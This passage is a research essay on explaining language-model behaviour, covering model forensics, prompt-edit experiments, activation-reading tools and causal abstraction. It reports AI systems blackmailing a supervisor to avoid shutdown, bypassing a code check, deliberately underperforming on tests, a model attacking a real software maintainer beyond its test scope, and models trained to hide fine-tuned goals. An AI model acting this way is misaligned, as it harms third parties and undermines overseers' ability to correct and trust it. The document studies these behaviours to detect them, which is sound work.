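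The description "it wants to finish its task" fits some evidence less well. In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most models in the study still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have shared their goals. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad.

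*If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites two later results that complicate the survival reading here too. The prompt had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on whether it blackmailed anyone. The remaining 18% still needs an explanation, but the second result suggests that quoting what a model wrote about survival isn't enough to provide one.

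### Choosing between descriptions at the same level

"It wants to survive" and "it wants to finish its task and doesn't know which instruction comes first" are both goal descriptions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda chose between them by creating a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions, much as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin away from the far end in CoinRun. Although Rajamanoharan and Nanda are interpretability researchers, they overturned the survival description without reading the network's activations. A wrong goal description may therefore only need to be replaced with a better one, and the need for revision is not in itself evidence that the correct explanation must be in terms of mechanisms.

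A model's written reasoning is closer to a person's testimony than to a record of their brain activity. It uses the same vocabulary of aims and beliefs as the descriptions that researchers want to test, and it may leave out or misreport what influenced the model's actions. It can still be part of what causes those actions, because the model writes it before acting and takes it as input for everything it writes afterwards.

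This case is compatible with explanatory dependence. Something in Gemini's weights and activations made it favour the task over the shutdown order in most runs, and obey the order once the user said it took priority. Tracing that process would show why the new description is true. But the case counts against evidential dependence, at least for this question, because researchers found good reasons to prefer one description without tracing the process. An internal measure might be more useful for detecting a mild preference for survival, which could have no visible effect when clear instructions outweigh it. Researchers would first have to show that the measure responds to such a preference and not merely to the topic of shutdown.

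### Investigating a model's motives

Researchers have begun to turn this kind of inquiry into a general method, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls model forensics. The aim is to find out why a model did something alarming, and in particular whether it knowingly went against what the user intended (misalignment) or caused harm without realising (a mistake).

*Model Incrimination*, the accompanying research paper, describes a two-step procedure and its use in six test environments. The investigators first read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about its motives. They then change the prompt or the environment and check whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Since nobody knows the true motive in advance, they look for agreement between experiments with different weaknesses.

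The case for the method includes ten examples of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a more innocent explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. It took the material for an attempt to manipulate it, and training had taught it to ignore such attempts. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test because it interpreted a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to underperform. In both cases, investigators replaced a sinister description of what the model wanted with a description of what it believed about its situation. But these examples were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often the sinister explanation is right.

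A dispute about o3 shows that an innocent explanation can also be accepted too quickly. When investigators removed the confusing parts of R1's maths test, R1 stopped underperforming. The same changes had the same effect on o3, which suggested that it had been confused too. Researchers who had studied o3 in a similar test objected that confusion could not explain everything they had seen. In their data, o3 underperformed when high scores would prevent its deployment or lead developers to erase some of its knowledge, but not when high scores had other consequences. The investigators suspected that a line in the prompt about whether the model could be deployed caused this difference. The other researchers then showed that the pattern remained without that line, and the investigators accepted that this answered their objection. The other researchers claimed only that avoiding these consequences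 explained some of the behaviour, and their evidence again came from comparing prompts.

Model forensics defines a motivation as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain what a model does in many contexts. This definition is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and its proponents say they adopted it largely because a model may be "split-brained", believing something at one point in a text and not at another. One circuit might also drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. A simple factor could then predict the model's behaviour well even if nothing inside the model corresponded to a single motive. The definition lets researchers work without examining the mechanism, but they worry that facts about the mechanism could make their results misleading.

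### Is Kimi K2 Thinking lazy?

One of the forensic cases concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The investigators asked it to set up an automatic check for a certain type of error in a software library and then save its changes. The library already contained many of these errors, so the check blocked the model from saving until it had fixed them all. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by bypassing the check. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

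The investigators first asked whether Kimi was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it should have used workarounds less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly with the number of errors. If it had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have advised doing so when the investigators described the situation as someone else's, but it never did.

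They then asked whether Kimi knew that it was going against the user's wishes. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would find the workaround. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after using a workaround than after fixing all the errors.

*Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi's laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. The second conclusion is less secure, as the paper acknowledges. Kimi might have suspected a test, failed to understand what the choice of review meant, or known that it was breaking the rules and been unwilling to cover it up. A low rate of workarounds also makes concealment harder to detect. If Kimi hid its work after one in ten workarounds, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing no concealment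 in 100 runs with 13 workarounds.

"Laziness" explains more than the original observation because it also predicted how the workaround rate would change with the number of errors. But fewer errors also mean a better chance of fixing them all, so a model whose only goal was to finish successfully might show the same trend. Comparing a hundred trivial errors with a few very difficult ones could separate the two explanations. A lazy model should use workarounds more often on the long, easy job, while a model trying to avoid failure should use them more often on the difficult one. This test would again compare two goal descriptions, and it would not require access to the model's activations.

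Kimi's view of its own conduct also depends on how researchers ask about it. In another forensic environment, it sometimes read a file containing the secret number it was supposed to guess. When researchers continued the conversation and asked whether this was legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time. When they presented the same record as someone else's, it never said yes. A person who answered like this might be making excuses, but Kimi may have no settled opinion to hide.

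### Replaying an incident

A much more serious gap between what a model says and what it does appeared in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

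During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it believed this and would otherwise have stopped, the attack was a mistake in the forensic sense. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the incident in a simulation. They took the summary of its earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

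With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. The explicit instruction therefore sharply reduced the attacks when the evidence alone had not, much as a clear ranking of instructions had changed Gemini's behaviour.

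The mistaken belief is thus a poor explanation of the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions because they would let it carry on. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI system, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think the underlying motive was probably to complete the task, but they are cautious because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

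These results also don't show that the model knew it was attacking a real person. Its answers show what it concluded when asked, and it may not have concluded the same thing during the attack. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replayed runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a similar gap in a scenario about sending confidential files to an outsider. The model almost always refused when it had to choose between performing the action and refusing. When it had to state its next action in words or use a software tool, it chose the harmful action in all ten samples of each kind. A single preference about leaking files would not explain both results without some account of how the form of the answer affected the model's choice.

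Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which the models could attack someone outside the test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never did. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If these statements are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack in a scenario with fewer obstacles, and Opus 5.5 would not. The prediction about Opus 5.5 is hard to check, because recent Claude models often suspect that such scenarios are tests of their alignment, and may behave differently when they don't.

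## Does reading a model's activations improve explanations of its behaviour?

The researchers who investigated shutdown resistance and Kimi's workarounds revised goal descriptions without reading any activations, though they might have learned more by reading them. If evidential dependence holds, meaning that one must look inside a system to find out whether a description of its goals is true, then looking inside with adequate tools should at least help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether it does, using odd behaviour by language models in response to prompts that came mostly from real users.

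They judged an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. This test is close to Woodward's requirement that an explanation show how one thing depends on another. Researchers can also apply the test when nobody knows the true cause of a behaviour.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

Their procedure, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps.

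1. The researchers give a model thousands of prompts and collect 30 responses to each.
2. A second language model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows that behaviour.
3. An AI agent looks for the cause by running 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
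4. A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 responses. The error rate was about 57% with "upper" and "lower", and about 20% with "range" and "offset". The agent concluded that names suggesting the limits of a range had caused the mistakes.

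The agent also considered a goal description, that Gemma wasn't pointing out a bug because it wanted to stay helpful. Renaming the parameters can't rule this out, because it also removes the misleading names that Gemma might have been too tactful to mention. So the agent told Gemma to look for bugs. Gemma still got the range wrong in about 43% of responses, and the agent rejected the goal description. Tact can't easily explain those remaining errors, but it may have contributed to the original ones, since the instruction halved the error rate.

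Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they left out edits with effects in between. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Removing the rest of the script changed it by only about 6, so a claim about that edit would be false.

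### Predictions with and without the activations

The researchers then gave a language model the original conversation and one claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some of these predictors could also consult one of three tools, up to five times per claim:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.
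- A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models trained together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description.
- A sparse autoencoder, the tool that turned up the toxic persona feature, here listed the most active features at chosen points in the conversation, each with a short description of what it responds to.

Earlier work gave good reason to expect the tools to help. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) had found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests that involved uncovering what researchers had trained into a model.

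The score below is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. All 1,294 claims are about Gemma.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
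| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for using the tools.

Information about behaviour did help. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of thousands of experiments on itself, and it became about as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting the results of new ones. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same results, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, which suggests that Qwen's improvement didn't depend on access to its own internal states.

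### The missing link between cause and behaviour

The tools helped in some cases and misled the predictor in others. For the randomNum function, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed the predictor towards the misleading names. In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The autoencoder's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because he is famous. Gemma had actually copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the behaviour disappeared when the agent changed that setting. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

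Karvonen and colleagues attribute the overall failure to missing causal information in the tools' outputs. The outputs almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but these were usually already visible in the conversation. Predicting the edit's effect requires knowing whether that part of the prompt causes the behaviour. The researchers checked 479 true claims and found that the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three.

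Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training does not reward these autoencoders for getting such links right. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. Suppose the description is "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the goal description in the second half could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

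Some evidence suggests that the descriptions pick out states that affect behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a couplet. At the end of the first line, the autoencoder's description suggested a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited a few related words in the description, then steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. The steering worked about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits find a state that affects the output, but point out that the evidence for this is the steering, not the accuracy of the reconstruction.

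Better autoencoders may still not show what caused a model's behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave autoencoders activations from several layers and from earlier in the text, and rewarded them for true statements about the text. These changes improved results on most tests. One exception was a test with 31 multiple-choice questions, where a mark indicated the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the autoencoder's description whether the mark was responsible. None of the changes helped with this. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

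The activations from one run record what the network did with one prompt. Its response to another prompt depends on its weights, and many different sets of weights could produce the same activations on the first prompt. A tool that reads only activations therefore misses part of the mechanism, such as the kernels the Sokoban network uses to form its plans. Karvonen and colleagues also consider the possibility that the activations do contain the causal links and current tools fail to report them.

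### Uncovering what training put there

Reading activations has been much more useful for finding out what a model was fine-tuned to do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and the original it was made from on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text, and calculated the average difference between their activations on the first five tokens (words or parts of words):

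δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before).

The researchers translated δ into the words it most resembled and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

An agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. An agent that could only send prompts, with a limit of 50, did so for 39%. One of the models had been fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, which had given it a preference for cats. The first agent discovered this preference without prompting the model.

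However, Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learned to keep one subject active all the time because every training example concerned it. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data for some of the models trained on false facts, the agents mostly failed. The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left few or no traces.

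Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*, using 56 models that were each fine-tuned to behave in one of 14 ways and then trained not to admit it. Some of these behaviours are naturally described as goals, such as secretly getting users attached to the model or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

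With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best results came from tools that don't use activations. One of them had the model continue the openings of texts on many subjects, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. The effect of tools that read or alter activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. After the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of it. After the stronger kind, they made the agent slightly worse on average.

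One model was hiding a bias against AI regulation. The agent found it in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the text-continuation tool. Reading the activations therefore helped, but it wasn't the only way to find the bias.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. For example, another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests checked for. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent investigating the model asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

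### Planted and natural behaviour

A planted behaviour often activates concepts that seem out of place. If a model is hiding the word "moon", an investigator can look for active concepts that the conversation doesn't mention. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this strategy fails for the behaviours in their study, because the cause is usually part of the prompt. In the randomNum case, the concept of a range between two limits was active, but that is expected when the prompt contains the words "max" and "min".

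The investigators also had different tasks. Minder and colleagues' agent had to say what was unusual about a model in general, and could compare it with the original model. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors had to say which detail of a particular prompt had made a difference, and had no second model to compare.

Even among planted behaviours, how easily a behaviour can be detected depends heavily on how the model was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models one of three quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles and three other techniques still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. The researchers also had models learn the quirks by imitating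 the original models' answers. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators.

This is a problem for anyone who uses a tool's reading to test a description of a model's goals. Judging by what the models recommend, "It prefers Italian food" is about equally true of all those with that quirk, so a tool's failure to find the preference in one of them doesn't show that the preference is absent. The failure may also come from the tool. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how oracles trained on the activations of a model that is hiding a concept can learn not to report that concept.

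### Dependence in fact and usefulness in practice

CHIVE gives good evidence that explaining a model's behaviour does not require reading its activations, at least with present tools and for the kinds of behaviour it covers. The evidence bears less directly on goals, because most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices. It also gives no reason to doubt that behaviour has a mechanistic explanation. Renaming two parameters corrected Gemma's arithmetic because of what the network does with those names. The experiment established that the names matter but not how they override the calculation, which a mechanistic explanation would have to include. A goal could likewise depend entirely on a mechanism that nobody can yet read well enough to improve predictions of behaviour.

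The test's design also favoured people who don't look inside the model. Every correct answer came from editing a prompt, so every behaviour had a cause that people could find that way. A co-author makes this point in a commentary on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He calls the test fair and its result a reason to think less of the tools for looking inside models, but he expects them to be most useful where experiments on behaviour are hard to run. For example, researchers might want to know whether a model passed up a chance to kill someone only because it suspected a test. They would need to see what it does without that suspicion, and it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a chatbot could kill a person.

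Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used natural-language autoencoders to look for signs that Claude suspects a test without saying so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would follow the same pattern. Even if Claude does suspect a test, it might have behaved well without that suspicion. Researchers could check this by using steering to suppress the suspicion and seeing whether Claude still behaves well. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictors use steering, because it comes too close to running the experiment being predicted.

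## Networks with more than one correct internal explanation

Even a perfect tool for reading activations might not lead researchers to a single explanation of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check huge numbers of possible explanations. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each and one output.

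There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers yes if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers yes if either check succeeds. To explain the network, researchers have to say which steps it uses and which units carry them out.

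Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections. They tested each circuit by deleting everything outside it and running what was left, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of over 45,000 explanations. In a second search, they started from two algorithms and looked for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and they found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

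As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

The 85 circuits are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the test shows that each would be enough if everything else were removed, not that the intact network relies on it. If any one of a ship's three pumps can keep it afloat, each will pass a test in which the crew switches off the other two, but the ship doesn't have three rival explanations for staying afloat. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) find that language models often run different mechanisms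 in parallel, such as memorised facts alongside a general rule. A full explanation can list all of these mechanisms. The hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit are harder to reconcile, because they assign different functions to the same units.

### Swapping values between two inputs

The second search used causal abstraction, a tested mapping under which changes to a network's internals have the effects that a simpler model predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is yes for two identical shapes and two identical faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces, because the objects differ within each pair.

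An obvious algorithm for this compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that implements it. If the numbers x₁ to x₄ stand for the four objects, the first hidden layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The units h₁ and h₂ are equal only if the first pair matches, and h₃ and h₄ are equal only if the second pair does. An output of zero means yes and a positive output means no. In the proposed mapping, h₁ and h₂ together carry the result of the first comparison, and h₃ and h₄ together carry the result of the second. The following swap tests this mapping.

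1. Run the network on (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs match, so the hidden values are (0, 0, 0, 0) and the answer is yes.
2. Run it on (1, 0, 1, 0). Neither pair matches, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1, 0) and the answer is again yes.
3. Run the first input again, but replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the second. The hidden values are now (1, 0, 0, 0).
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The first comparison now says "different" and the second still says "same", so the algorithm answers no.
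5. Check the network's output. It is positive, so the network also answers no.

Neither input leads to a no by itself, which makes the agreement good evidence for the mapping. In general, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network run with change i) = algorithm run with change ω(i)

for every permitted change i. Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. In practice, researchers try many swaps and measure how often the two sides agree.

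Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on the same task could not match the algorithm to any groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the activations, which means replacing each activation with a certain weighted sum of the activations.

### When every algorithm fits

A rotation is a simple mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any mapping is allowed, a network matches every algorithm for the task it performs. They assume that:

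- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption means that no layer loses any information about the input, so an unrestricted mapping can recover the input from the activations and calculate what any given algorithm would have done with it. The third assumption ensures that, after a swap, some activations always lead to the answer the algorithm requires. Choosing such a mapping is like writing a codebook after seeing the message, with enough freedom to make the message decode to anything.

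Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings of varying complexity. On the task with two pairs, rotations matched a trained network much less well in its third layer than in earlier layers, but a complex non-linear mapping matched it almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex mappings agreed with the algorithm on over 80% of swaps even when the network was untrained and had random weights.

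The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm uses the order of the names to output the one that should come next, here "Juana". The models had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and the two smallest never learned the task. At every size, the match between the model and the algorithm was perfect before training. An untrained model can't be following the algorithm in any interesting sense, so the mapping must have produced the match.

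The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry much earlier, arguing that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any program. Chalmers replied that the object's causal relations must mirror the program's, and many people thought this solved the problem. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem raises the problem again for a definition that already includes causal relations.

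The problem extends to goals. Suppose a network has memorised the right move for every situation in the nine-room mazes and meets the five assumptions. By the theorem, some mapping matches it to an algorithm that locates the cheese and works out a route. We could not then use unrestricted causal abstraction to distinguish a runner that looks up its moves from one that plans them, the distinction that mattered to Block.

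### Which mappings should count?

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Results from the largest language model give this some support. A complex mapping matched the algorithm at every stage of training, whereas rotations came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. Allowing only linear mappings would also miss some real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and the symbol's position in the pattern's size. No rotation can separate the identity from the position.

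Requiring the mapping to work in new cases is easier to justify. If a child solves the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to still solve it when up and down arrows replace the faces. If the child failed, we would conclude that they had learned something narrower. Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping in this way on the sentences about giving. After being trained with one set of names, it did badly on sentences with other names, which suggests that it had memorised its examples.

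Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense under such a mapping, but they think this may explain very little. They imagine a system that compares the first pair and then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without separately comparing the second pair. An observer can still infer the missing comparison from the first comparison and the answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. But to change only the "first comparison", the observer has to alter two things at once, including the rule that produces the answer. Geiger and colleagues doubt that mapping an algorithm onto a system in such an unnatural way would help anyone predict how the system handles new objects. They think that which mappings are natural enough may depend on the type of system, the task and what we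 want to explain.

These restrictions do little to narrow down the explanations of the XOR network. It has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are no new cases in which a rival explanation could fail. The search for circuits also already avoided elaborate mappings by interpreting each unit separately. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't leave just one either, and Méloux and colleagues ask why we should dismiss a quite different explanation because it involves one more unit. Larger tasks may rule out more explanations, since they offer more chances to catch a wrong one. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. Nobody has shown that large networks have only one explanation.

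### Is there an explanation waiting to be extracted?

Some researchers believe there is a right explanation even when current tests can't identify it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the network's activations at every layer, not just its final output.

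Their argument adapts one that philosophers use to defend science. If a theory were completely wrong, its success in predicting new observations would be a miracle, so successful theories are probably close to the truth. Similarly, if an explanation predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of intervening on them, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

This is a good reason to think that networks that handle new cases well have real structure inside them, but a weaker reason to think that only one account of that structure is correct, because the rival explanations of the XOR network all passed Méloux and colleagues' tests perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that a stricter test would eliminate most of these explanations. But they accept that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts people bring to it, how much precision they want and what they plan to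 do with it. To keep a single ur-explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have to treat the other good explanations as simplifications of it.

Williams and colleagues reject the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". The number of features a sparse autoencoder extracts, for example, depends on how researchers set it up, and a broad feature in one autoencoder may correspond to several narrow ones in another. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct set of features to find, though many researchers see this variation as a defect of the tool. They suggest that researchers should instead judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and control the network for a particular purpose.

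They draw on explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models for different aims. Mitchell (2023), in *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, gives the example of protein folding. Physicists model the protein's energy and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe the water more realistically but leave out the other molecules in a cell. Biologists include those molecules, some of which help the protein fold. Each model omits something that another includes, so scientists can't simply translate one into another. Mitchell hopes that scientists can integrate such models, but Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and complexity without integration*, argue that integration is sometimes neither desirable nor achievable. The philosopher Angela Potochnik similarly holds that the world is too complex for one comprehensive explanation.

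Mitchell's three models of the protein differ in the questions they are used to answer or in what they simplify, whereas Méloux and colleagues held both the question and the kind of simplification fixed and still found conflicting explanations of the XOR network. A pluralist can accept all three protein models without taking a view on whether a particular unit in the XOR network computes "and" or "or".

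### Useful, real and fundamental

Pluralism about levels can mean that many levels are useful, that many are equally real, or that none is fundamental. Accepting one of these claims does not require accepting the others.

The claim about usefulness is hard to deny, but it is compatible with goal descriptions depending on mechanisms. "Wants the cheese" can be the most useful description for predicting a left turn and still be true because of the network's weights.

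A process can depend on lower-level mechanisms and still be as real as they are. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists find mechanisms inside mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing is one step in a larger process, and the opening and closing of channels in the neuron's membrane explains the firing. The firing depends on the channels but is no less real than they are. Mitchell also accepts that everything in nature has physical components, and denies only that this makes the models of physics superior to all others.

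Only the claim that there is no base would directly undermine dependence, and to assess it we need a clearer idea of what a level is. *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List, 2022) defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories for describing the world. One way to make this precise is to ask which possibilities a description groups together. A level is higher than another if it makes only some of the other's distinctions. The two algorithms for XOR are a small example. Each pair of digits in the table is an input to the network, and we assume that the activations differ for all four inputs.

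| Description | Inputs it doesn't distinguish |
|---|---|
| All the activations | None |
| Whether at least one input is 1, and whether both are | 01 and 10 |
| Whether only the first is 1, and whether only the second is | 00 and 11 |
| The output | 01 and 10; 00 and 11 |

The descriptions in the middle rows correspond to the two algorithms. Both are higher-level than the full activations and lower-level than the output, but neither is higher than the other, because each omits a distinction that the other includes. Levels therefore can't always be ranked in a single order. List makes the same point about biology and geology, which may both be higher than physics although neither is higher than the other.

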